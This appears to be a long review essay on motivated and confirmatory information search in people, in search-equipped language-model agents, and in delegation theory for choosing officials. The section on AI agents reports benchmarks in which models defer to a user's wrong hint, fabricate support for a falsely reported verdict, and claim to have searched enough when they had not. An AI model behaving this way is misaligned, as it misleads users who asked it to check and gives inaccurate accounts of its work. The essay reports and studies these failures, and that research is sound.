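To test whether the changed search reduced harm, Chen and Heese simulated people who searched like the comparison group but chose like those with money at stake. For each belief at which the comparison group had stopped, they drew a choice from those that people with money at stake had made at the same belief. The simulated people caused harm 38% of the time, compared with 32% for the real people with money at stake (*p* = 0.046). This suggests that searching for good news prevented some of the harm that the money would otherwise have caused.

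The simulation may exaggerate the benefit, though. People with money at stake who stop while the evidence is still unclear may be more likely than average to take the money regardless of the evidence. If so, their choices are a poor guide to what everyone else would have chosen at the same belief.

### Choosing not to know

Most experiments on motivated search give people one chance to look, and looking reveals the whole truth. In the standard game, which Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007, one option pays the chooser $6 and the other $5. Another person receives $5 from one option and $1 from the other, and the chooser can find out which by clicking a button. If clicking shows that the $6 option gives the other person $1, the chooser has to pick between money and fairness. In the original experiment, 44% of choosers never clicked the button.

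*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided the information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were told without being given a choice. Some of the difference in generosity between people who look and people who don't therefore comes from who they are rather than from looking.

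People also fail to click for reasons that have nothing to do with excuses. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 of the studies. In these, 45% of participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies and depended heavily on the design. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Inattention and limited memory may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance. Studies in Norway and studies of donations found no effect.

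A comparison group with no money at stake helps to separate these reasons. Among the people Chen and Heese allowed to choose without drawing a ball, 15% of those with money at stake did so, compared with 7% of the others. The money therefore accounted for about half of the ignorance. Exley and Kessler (2023) later added a similar comparison group to the standard game and got the same result. Grossman and Hua also report that people readily click when ignorance would not serve as an excuse, even if the design leaves them ignorant by default, which a general dislike of effort would not explain.

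The 15% is far below the usual 40%, and Chen and Heese suggest that being able to sample slowly encourages people to look. This makes sense for someone who is fishing for the answer she wants. A single click could give her a conclusive answer she doesn't want, while a first ball can only shift the odds a little, and she can stop if she likes what she sees.

### News about oneself

In the Bonn experiment, a person who received bad news could clear her conscience by giving up €1.25. There is no similar remedy for bad news about one's own intelligence. Eil and Rao (2011) found that the higher people already believed they ranked in IQ or looks, the more they would pay for information about how they compared with others. Those expecting bad news were therefore the least keen to hear it, which is the opposite of seeking more evidence in the hope of good news. The results probably differ because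 people in the Bonn experiment could do something about the answer, though neither experiment varied this.

Castagnetti and Schmacker, in *Protecting the Ego* (2022), let people choose the kind of feedback they would receive about either their rank on an IQ test or a random number. Both groups earned money for accurate beliefs, so both should have chosen the most informative feedback. The IQ group did so less often, and many of them preferred feedback that would make a bad result less conspicuous. When they got a bad result, they adjusted their beliefs too little, unlike the random-number group. The IQ group as a whole remained overconfident. The two tasks were mathematically identical, so the IQ group's preference for vaguer feedback must have come from wanting to think well of themselves.

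The participants' choice of feedback was linked to their misreading of it. Someone who responded rationally to vague feedback could not expect it to improve her view of herself on average, but it helped these participants because they underreacted to it.

Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, found a related failure in how people interpret what others leave out. Participants read messages from senders who could withhold unfavourable details, so vague messages should have made them suspicious. They were less suspicious when suspicion implied something bad about themselves than when the subject was neutral, and no more suspicious than in the neutral case when it would have flattered them.

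Merely pleasant news does not seem to have this effect. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which more than 1,500 people judged whether to trust good or bad news about cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. They trusted both equally, and the estimate is precise enough to be evidence against even modest effects. The players in the factory game, by contrast, had their own points at stake. An official who hopes a new drug works but has no bonus depending on it may therefore be less biased than the laboratory results suggest.

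Some patterns that look like avoidance can arise without any wish to avoid bad news. Investors check their portfolios less often after poor results than after good ones, which economists call the ostrich effect. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) shows that an agent who only weighs the cost of checking against its use can behave this way, because the best time to check again may depend on what the last check showed. The paper claims only that checking less after bad news does not prove that investors are avoiding pain, not that real investors are rational.

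### Picking sources

Much of the evidence that people seek agreement comes from studies in which they choose what to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) combined 91 such studies, covering nearly 8,000 participants. People preferred material that supported their existing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36).

That average is weak evidence about motive, because many people in the urn experiments also sought agreement without any stake in the answer. The conditions that changed the preference are better evidence. It was stronger when the issue touched on people's values, and weaker when they were confident of their view. By Montanari and Nunnari's rule, people who only wanted the most useful source would have leaned furthest towards agreement when they were confident. Hart and colleagues found the opposite, as we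 would expect if people seek reassurance when they feel unsure. Participants preferred opposing material when it was useful for a task they had to complete.

*Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions* (Innocenti and Rohde, 2025) reports an experiment with money at stake in which a motive worked in an unexpected direction. The experiment used a panel drawn at random from the German population. Participants in groups of four decided how much of their own money to put into a shared fund without knowing whether the fund's return was high or low. If it was high, the group gained from contributions, but each member still did better by keeping her money. If it was low, contributing was wasteful. Participants could consult one of two free sources. One usually reported a high return but sometimes proved that it was low, and the other did the reverse.

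Most people (87%) took some information, and 65% of those chose the source that usually reported a low return. What they had been told about the chances made no significant difference to this choice, contrary to what Che and Mierendorff's model predicts. Selfish people were more likely than others to choose the source that usually reported a high return, even though the other source's usual report would have given them a reason to keep their money. Innocenti and Rohde think selfish people wanted proof that contributing was pointless, which only the source they favoured could supply, while more generous people wanted proof that it was worthwhile.

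This is weaker evidence of a motive than the Bonn experiment, because the study did not randomly assign selfishness. Innocenti and Rohde classified people partly by the reasons they gave for contributing, after they had made the decision. A second measure, based on people's willingness to contribute to environmental protection, gave a result in the same direction.

People can also stop early without wanting a particular result, because a first impression has made them too sure. In an experiment described in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators knew how a candidate's group had performed relative to another group, and could ask for information about the candidate before giving a final assessment. Each point of advantage for the candidate's group raised the initial assessment by 0.28 percentage points among evaluators who asked for nothing more, and by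 0.14 among those who did ask. Those who did not ask also gave more biased final assessments. The evaluators who most needed the information were therefore the least likely to ask for it, as one would expect from belief bias alone.

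## Do AI agents that search for evidence do the same?

Many AI systems now use a language model to gather evidence. The model writes search queries, opens some of the results and decides when it has enough to answer a question. Researchers can follow such an agent more closely than they can a person, because its log contains every query, every result it saw and every document it opened. They can also write the documents themselves, so they know what a good search would have found.

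### A hint from the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models. They generated 200 small collections of very short documents about people and works that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. For each collection, they asked who had written a certain work. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, three later documents named someone else, and the rest were irrelevant. A search returned up to three titles with a few words of text each, and the agent could open any document to read it in full. It could make up to eight searches or openings in total before answering.

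Each model answered the same questions with and without a hint. In the hinted version, the user said who they thought the author was, naming the wrong one, but added that they were unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost because of the hint. The other columns compare results without and with the hint. "Counter-evidence" means a document that names the right author, and the last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened one.

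| Model | Accuracy lost | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Opened it but gave a wrong answer naming the hinted author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
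| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty answers that Xiao and Yu left it out of this comparison.

The two GPT-5.6 models usually failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries with the hint and 14% without it, and a search engine that matches keywords favours documents containing that name. Searching for the name is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense and, as with Wason's rule, it had little chance of refuting the guess in this set-up. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether the models were seeking support for the hint or just copying the name into the search box. Sol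 opened counter-evidence 66 times despite the hint and never followed the hint afterwards.

Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found it and mostly opened it, but still gave the wrong answer. Their problem looks more like the misreading of evidence that Rabin and Schrag describe than a biased choice of evidence, and it needs a different remedy.

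### Telling the agent to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two extra instructions on six of the models, with the wrong hint still in place. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading answer before finishing. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
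|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling Sol to search for contrary evidence restored nearly all the accuracy it had lost. An instruction to read both sides helped less, probably because an agent that has seen only the hinted name can obey it without searching further. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before, so the instruction to search for contrary evidence must have changed how it used the documents.

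MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 percentage points more often when told to search for it, but became less accurate. Good's proof about free evidence doesn't cover an agent that misreads it, and MiniMax often misread these documents even without a hint. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, so I would not use them to pick an instruction for a particular model. They do show that you can't judge a remedy by how much contrary evidence the agent opens.

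### Is it bias or deference?

Following a hint can be reasonable, because a user's guess is evidence. When the hint was right, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points. Luna therefore does better with hints than without them if users are right more than about 59% of the time (43.5 / (43.5 + 30.5)). But these users had asked the agent to check, and a check that leans towards their guess is less useful to them. If an official mentions her hunch when she asks an AI agent to look into a drug, the agent may repeat the hunch and add citations.

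Xiao and Yu accept that their result could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. One of their other results makes attachment to one's own ideas look less important. When they asked models to state a first guess before searching, accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically detectable. This is weak evidence because a model has little reason to hold any particular view about an invented book.

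In a separate test, the agent began with a record of ten unproductive searches. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in only 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models also switched less often after the unproductive searches, by 4 to 17 percentage points. It made no detectable difference whether Xiao and Yu described the failed work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. The agents seem to have continued the line of search they were given, whoever had started it.

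Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that each of four models had answered wrongly from memory, put the wrong answer back into the conversation, and supplied passages containing the right one. When the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident statement, three of the four models lost at most two points of accuracy, and Nemotron lost 16. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 33 points and gpt-oss lost 13, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed. User pressure therefore reduced accuracy more than the model's own earlier error did, but the insistent message was also worded differently, which may explain some of the gap.

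AI agents can also search well and then defer to a wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false report of an expert's verdict made AI judges abandon some of their correct verdicts, even though they gathered their own evidence. When larger models deferred, they had usually reached the right answer first. Smaller models more often stopped searching at the first evidence that agreed with the reported verdict, or made up support for it.

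### Testing one's own guess

In rule-discovery tasks, the agent has nobody to defer to. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's number task for language models, using a variety of hidden rules. Each game began with three numbers that fitted the rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed three more numbers and learned whether they fitted. Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, counting twice the three Qwen3 models, which they ran both with and without extended reasoning.

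They recorded how often each model stated the right rule at any point. They also divided the number of tests that should fail if the model's guess was right by the number that should pass. This ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model ran more tests that should pass than tests that should fail. At 0.14, about one test in eight should fail. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

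The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias, because Klayman and Ha's objection to Wason applies to it too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on most of their rules being broad. The ratio also doesn't explain all the differences in success. With extended reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model solved 41% of games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

They then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. In "Dual-Goal", they asked it to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't, so that a "no" would be an example of the second rule. For the six models that used extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. For the five that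 did not, it rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

Training can preserve part of the gain without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and the trained models did better than before even without it. They also improved on a different puzzle, in which the model works out which objects switch on a machine, though by less than if they had been given the prompt. The smaller model also became better at correcting its own mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The larger model improved too little to rule out chance.

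### Stopping too soon

Every game in that experiment lasted 45 rounds, so it can't show when a model would have chosen to stop. In other tests the agent decides when to stop, and many agents stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping agents in an online shop designed to steer their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when the best one was on a later page. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had.

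*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that examines each step of an agent's search as well as its final answer. *DoGBench* (2026) cites that paper as finding that, in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents tend to settle on the first explanation that looks defensible. When an external program refused to let them finish, they searched further, but in one logged run the extra work did not change the conclusion.

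An agent that resists a user's hint can still stop too soon. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, agents could search or open documents only three times, and the first page of results contained one document for the wrong answer and one for the right answer. Listing the wrong document first made nine of the ten models clearly more likely to choose the wrong answer. The user's hint had not affected Opus 5, but when the wrong document came first, it did not open the right one in 142 of 200 runs, and it gave the wrong answer in about two-fifths of those 142. It never chose the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document.

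### Stopping too late

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found the opposite error. They gave agents a search tool that could break and start returning irrelevant paragraphs. The models judged 97–100% of the broken tool's results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

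Giving the agents more information or instructions mostly changed when they stopped, without making them respond to the evidence. The smaller models, once they knew their budget, tended to answer at the last permitted step. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models answered at the sixteenth step instead of the eighth and were no more accurate. Writing a stopping rule or a price per search into the prompt worked only partly. A rule in the surrounding software that forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row worked for every model. It raised Haiku's average success across six test conditions from 50% to 60%.

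More evidence doesn't always end the search either. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passage before it began searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it still searched until it reached its 20-round limit and then returned no answer.

In Wald's model and in Che and Mierendorff's, we can infer something about an agent's costs and preferences from when it stops gathering evidence, but not if it stops at a deadline. Experimenters infer people's preferences from when they stop. Anyone who did the same with an agent that stops at a deadline could mistake its habit of stopping then for a preference.

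### Does confidence decide when they search?

Models show a similar gap when deciding whether to start searching. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models trivia questions and measured their confidence in their answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions and offered a search tool. They told the model that the tool gave reliably correct answers and that it should use the tool only if it was unsure. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident.

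The relationship was generally only moderate. There was almost none for Mistral's stated confidence, or for a measure of Llama's confidence based on the probabilities it gave to possible replies. Some models answered without searching when their measured confidence was near zero, and some searched when it was high. Better calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right, were not reliably more consistent. Pal and colleagues point out that their measurements may not capture whatever the model relies on when it acts. If so, the gap between confidence and behavior would partly be a fault in the measure, but such scores would still be an unreliable guide for a principal deciding when an agent had searched enough.

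### Agents with nothing to gain

None of these experiments gave an agent a reason to want a particular answer. A planted hypothesis resembles belief bias, or a user's opinion, more than the official's bonus. Ilinov and colleagues showed that a preference and a prior can produce the same choices, but their proof concerns an agent that gathers evidence whenever it is worth the effort. The agents that kept searching after calling the results useless don't fit that description, so we can't assume that an AI agent with a stake in the outcome would behave like one given a hint.

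The figures will also go out of date quickly, because Claude models ranged from no detectable loss to 15 points in the same test and companies have released newer models since. Xiao and Yu's documents were also only about 17 words long, so reading both sides takes much less work than it would for a drug's trial reports. To test directly whether preference affects when agents stop, researchers could follow Chen and Heese's design by rewarding a random half of the agents for one conclusion and then comparing when the two halves stop.

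## How good are decisions delegated to an agent that learns this way?

An agency can't always find out why its official searches as she does, but it can ask how often she is right and whether someone else would be right more often. Ilinov and colleagues show that the agency can usually improve on an official who has no bonus and shares its prior by choosing someone less sure than itself.

### Who pays for the search

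In *Delegated Expertise*, Demski and Sappington (1987) asked what contract a principal should offer an expert who chooses among a limited number of ways of finding out the state. The expert bears the effort of learning and the principal does not. For example, an official who reads trial reports for an agency gives up her own evenings. She stops when another hour of reading is no longer worth her time, but the agency would like her to go on because it gives up nothing when she does. She therefore learns too little for the agency, even if she has the same prior and wants the same decisions.

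The agency can't easily pay her to learn more, because neither side could prove how much effort she had put in or what she had concluded. Senkov (2023) makes this point in *Essays in Strategic Information Provision*, which contains a later version of his paper with Ilinov and colleagues.

Much of the older theory of delegation concerns an agent who already knows something the principal doesn't. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies one such case, in which the principal either acts on an algorithm's prediction or leaves the decision to a better-informed agent. The principal should delegate only if she would make the same choice as the agent given the agent's information, and more misalignment never helps her. Disagreement can help the principal when the agent hasn't learned anything yet, because it can change how much the agent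 finds out.

### The price of certainty

In the rational inattention model that Ilinov and colleagues use, the official isn't limited to particular trials or reviewers. She can design any signal she likes, and she pays in proportion to the uncertainty she expects it to remove. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a probability *q* it is

−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7, 0.33 at 0.9 and zero at certainty. A signal costs λ times the expected fall in entropy, so a larger λ means dearer information. (In earlier sections λ was the chance that a reviewer was ignorant. Here it is a price.) The official and the agency both get 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, but only the official pays for the signal.

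When λ = 1, the cost of information is high. For an official with a prior of 0.7, the small trial from the first section would cost about 0.16 but raise her chance of being right by only 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8. She wouldn't run it, and would instead design a weaker trial with a lower cost.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best signal has only two results, one that leads her to approve and one that leads her to reject. Suppose she approves at a belief *q*. Raising *q* slightly increases her payoff by 1 per unit of probability, but removing the extra entropy reduces it by λ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) per unit. The two are equal when the logarithm of the odds is 1/λ, so she approves at odds of *K* = e^(1/λ). By the same reasoning, she rejects at odds of 1/*K*. At λ = 1, she approves at a belief of about 0.73 and rejects at about 0.27.

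Her prior doesn't appear in this calculation, so if she learns at all, she acts at the same level of confidence wherever she starts, as she did in Wald's problem. (Senkov notes that other economists have derived the entropy cost from Wald's model.) The prior determines how far her belief has to move. If she starts at 0.7, weak favorable evidence is enough to bring her to 0.73, where she approves, while only strong evidence will bring her down to 0.27. Because her possible beliefs must average 0.7, she approves with probability (0.70 − 0.27)/(0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.93.

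If that prior is correct, 70 of every 100 drugs work. She approves about 93 drugs, of which 68 work and 25 don't, and rejects seven, of which five don't work. She is right about 97% of the time when the drug works, 16% of the time when it doesn't, and 73% of the time overall. If she had approved every drug without looking at any evidence, she would have been right 70% of the time. The evidence was worth about 0.031 to her and gathering it reduced her payoff by about 0.029, so she had only just enough reason to look.

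This is confirmatory learning with no bonus and no misreading. If she knew the truth she would approve 70 drugs, and she approves 93.

In general, if *o* is the official's prior odds that the drug works,

accuracy when the drug works = *K*(*K* − 1/*o*)/(*K*² − 1),

accuracy when it doesn't = *K*(*K* − *o*)/(*K*² − 1).

These hold while *o* is between 1/*K* and *K*. Outside that range she decides at once, so at λ = 1 an official who starts with a belief of 0.75 approves every drug without examining any evidence. Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, describe the same behaviour in investment decisions. Investors invest "blindly" in "sweet" conditions and don't invest in "sour" ones, and they gather no information in either case.

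### An official who is less sure

The agency, whose own prior is 0.7, now chooses among officials who differ only in their priors. The table shows what each official would do with 100 drugs, 70 of which work, when λ = 1.

| Official's prior | Working drugs approved (of 70) | Useless drugs approved (of 30) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 68.2 | 25.1 | 73.1 |
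| 0.60 | 61.5 | 14.8 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 51.2 | 8.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.4 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 62.5 |

The official at 0.60 is the best the agency can find. She decides correctly about 88% of the time when the drug works and 51% of the time when it doesn't. Compared with the official who shares the agency's prior, she rejects about seven more drugs that work and about ten more that are useless.

To see why 0.60 is best, average the two accuracies using the agency's own probabilities. If *P* is the agency's prior odds, the official's prior affects the result only through the quantity

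*P*/*o* + *o*,

which the agency wants to be as small as possible. It is smallest when *o* = √*P*. In terms of probabilities, an agency with a prior *p* should look for an official whose prior is

√*p* / (√*p* + √(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.7 this is about 0.604.

An official nearer to 0.5 has more to gain from learning, so she learns more. The official at 0.60 removes about three times as much entropy as the one at 0.7, and the one at 0.5 removes nearly four times as much. But the official at 0.5 tries as hard to avoid approving a useless drug as to avoid rejecting a working one, while the agency thinks working drugs are more than twice as common. She rejects 19 drugs that work. The agency therefore wants an official who learns more than a copy of itself would but still leans in the same direction as the agency.

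An agency always benefits from delegating to an official slightly less certain than itself, unless it is undecided or so sure that nobody's evidence could be worth having. An official who shares the agency's prior stops gathering evidence when the value of learning a little more equals its cost to her. The agency doesn't bear that cost, so it would gain if she learned more. A slightly less certain official does learn more, and her decisions are hardly any further from what the agency would want.

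The agency doesn't need to find exactly the right person. An official at even odds and one who shares the agency's odds are both right 73.1% of the time, because *P*/*o* + *o* is the same for both. An official whose odds lie between theirs does better than either. Senkov therefore advises looking for an expert who shares one's view but holds it less firmly.

But too much doubt is worse than too little. The official with a prior of 0.4 does the work of gathering a fair amount of evidence, yet the agency would have done better to approve everything. At λ = 1, delegation beats blanket approval only if the official's prior is between about 0.46 and 0.73. If the agency's prior is instead 0.8, an official who agrees with it learns nothing and is right 80% of the time. The best official has a prior of 0.67 and is right 81.6% of the time, while an undecided official is right only 73.1% of the time.

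The same comparison applies to agents whose values differ from the principal's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which is about delegation to AI agents, notes that people routinely use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' competence outweighs the difference in values. It adds that the principal is usually unsure about both the agent's values and its competence. In the drug example, an agency that knew only that its official's prior was between 0.5 and 0.7 could delegate safely, but one that couldn't rule out 0.4 or 0.75 would have less reason to.

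### How much it matters

The best official's prior doesn't depend on λ, but the gain from finding her does. Here are the percentages of right decisions at four values of λ, again for an agency with a prior of 0.7.

| λ | Official at 0.7 | Official at 0.60 | Official at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 0.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 62.2 |

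When evidence is easy to gather, every official learns nearly the whole truth, so it hardly matters whom the agency picks. When evidence is very hard to gather, even the best official learns almost nothing. The gain from picking the best official is largest in between, near the point where an official who shares the agency's prior gives up looking for evidence. For an agency with a prior of 0.7, the gain peaks at a little over four percentage points.

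The gap between the agency's prior and its ideal official's also varies. It is zero when the agency is undecided and small when the agency is nearly certain. It is widest, at 0.15, when the agency's prior is about 0.89 and its ideal official's is about 0.74.

All these figures assume that the agency's prior is right. If it isn't, the less certain official is usually the safer choice. If both officials would investigate, the less certain one is right more often whenever the true odds that a drug works are below the product of the two officials' odds. For example, the official at 0.60 is right more often than the one at 0.7 unless more than about 78% of drugs work.

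An agency that thinks one mistake is worse than the other should adjust its choice of official. Suppose it considers approving a useless drug twice as bad as rejecting a working one, while its officials only want to be right. By the same algebra, the best official then has a prior of 0.52 instead of 0.60. If the agency also cares about delay, it should choose someone whose prior is closer to its own, because it then shares the burden of the search.

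With more than two options, a less certain official also considers more of them. Suppose exactly one of three drugs works, the official has to pick one, and the agency assigns them probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. At λ = 1, an official who shares these beliefs never picks the third drug, even when it is the one that works. The best official for the agency starts with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. This official picks the third drug 13% of the time when it works, and chooses correctly 64% of the time overall, compared with 62% for the official who shares the agency's beliefs. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best official never considers fewer options than one who shares the principal's prior.

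### An official with a bonus

So far these officials have had no reason to prefer approval. The first section used a bonus of Δ = 0.5, with a right decision worth 2 more than a wrong one. Here a right decision is worth 1 more, so the equivalent bonus is 0.25.

At λ = 1, an official with that bonus approves once her belief reaches 0.61 and rejects only when it falls to 0.17. If she shares the agency's prior of 0.7, she approves every drug without gathering evidence. A bonus of 0.07 would be enough to have this effect, because she had so little reason to gather evidence even without a bonus. The agency then does no better by delegating than by approving every drug itself.

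The agency can repair this by choosing an official with the right prior. An official who gets the 0.25 bonus but thinks the drug has only a 0.47 chance of working approves 88% of the working drugs and rejects 51% of the useless ones, exactly like the official with no bonus who starts at 0.60. Like the official with no bonus, she is unsure whether to approve the drug, because she wants it approved but doubts that it works, so she gathers evidence. The uncertainty that matters, as Senkov says, is about which decision to make, and uncertainty about the state is only one source of it.

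This is the equivalence between preference bias and belief bias from the first section. It holds separately for working and useless drugs, so even if the agency later learned which drugs worked, it could not tell from the approvals which of the two officials had the bonus.

The agency could learn something by asking the officials how sure they were. When the official with no bonus approves, she thinks the drug has a 0.73 chance of working, while the one with the bonus thinks it has a 0.61 chance. But they may not answer honestly, since an official who knows that the agency is trying to detect a bonus has a reason to overstate her confidence.

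Paying officials for a particular decision can't do better than choosing the right official, because the two biases have the same effect on choices. If the agency could hire only people who share its prior of 0.7, it could get the decisions the right official would make by paying them about 0.19 for every rejection, but it would have to fund those payments.

Paying for right decisions, whichever way they go, instead makes accuracy worth more to the official, which has the same effect as making information easier to get. At λ = 1, a payment of 0.1 for each right decision raises the accuracy of the official at 0.7 from 73.1% to 75.0%. The agency pays 0.075 on average for a gain of 0.019 in accuracy, so the scheme is worthwhile only if a right decision is worth about four times as much to the agency as to the official. Ilinov and colleagues conclude that such payments don't help a principal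 who has a broadly like-minded agent, but they assume that money is costly to her. A health agency might well value a right decision that highly, but it would have trouble finding out which decisions were right, since nobody learns much about how a rejected drug would have done in use.

Senkov shows that when the official's payoffs break the equivalence, choosing an agent by her preferences can give results that no choice of prior can match. It also matters that the official and the agency agree on which decisions are right. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert's ideal decision differs somewhat from the principal's, and when the principal delegates, the expert learns which decision is best for himself and makes it.

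### Other ways of pricing evidence

The square-root rule comes from the entropy cost, under which the same evidence costs people different amounts depending on what they already believe. That may be reasonable if the cost is the effort of thinking the evidence through, but it makes little sense if the cost is the price of a clinical trial.

Senkov also reports results for two other information costs, neither of which depends on the official's prior. One measures the most a signal could tell anyone, whatever their prior. The other depends on how differently the signal behaves in the two states. He and his co-authors could solve the agency's problem only numerically. In both cases the best official was again less certain than the agency and leaned the same way, unless the agency was already nearly sure. But the best prior now changed with λ, and the agency delegated less when information was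 more costly. So the general advice seems to hold under all these costs, but the exact figure of 0.60 depends on which one is used.

The advice changes if the official can't choose what kind of evidence to gather. Suppose she can choose only how accurate a test to run, and any test is equally reliable whether or not the drug works. Her prior affects whether she runs a test but not which mistakes she makes. Every official who would run it serves the agency equally well, so the agency may as well hire an undecided one. The same is true if she can pay a fixed price to learn the truth. In the first section's example, where only the undecided agent thought it worth paying to learn the truth, a principal whose prior is 0.9 should choose that agent and would always get the right decision. In a third version, more effort gives the official a better chance of learning the truth, and the agency strictly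 prefers the most undecided person available.

So the agency's reason to want someone who leans its way depends on her being able to choose where to direct her attention. This fits an official who chooses which experts to consult and which studies to read better than one who must work through a fixed set of documents.

Che and Mierendorff's model, in which the official also chooses where to look for evidence, supports a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Its sceptics decide more accurately than its believers, so an agency that cared only about accuracy would want a sceptic, even a wholly undecided one.

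### Where the disagreement comes from

In the model, the agency and the official have different priors, know this, and don't change their minds because of it. If the official doubts the drug because she has read something the agency hasn't, her doubt is evidence, and the agency should lower its own prior when it learns of it. The official might also infer something from being chosen by the agency. Senkov and his co-authors avoid these complications by assuming that the two simply start from different opinions. This assumption is easier to accept for questions on which informed people have long disagreed than for whether a particular drug works, where most disagreement probably comes from people having read different things.

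The agency must also be able to see what each candidate believes. Senkov suggests that experts often have a public record of opinions, which they maintain because their reputation depends on it. But candidates who know that the agency wants someone slightly unsure may pretend to be, and Senkov leaves that problem aside.

There may also be few suitable candidates. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that anyone who decides to research a question must believe that the research will be fruitful, so those who become experts on it tend to be too optimistic about the quality of their own work. That isn't quite the same as believing that a given drug works, but an agency looking for doubt about a new class of drugs might have trouble finding it among people who have spent their careers on that class. On the other hand, Senkov cites a survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues which found that similar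 experts in similar conditions make extremely different judgements, so the agency should have a range of opinions to choose from.

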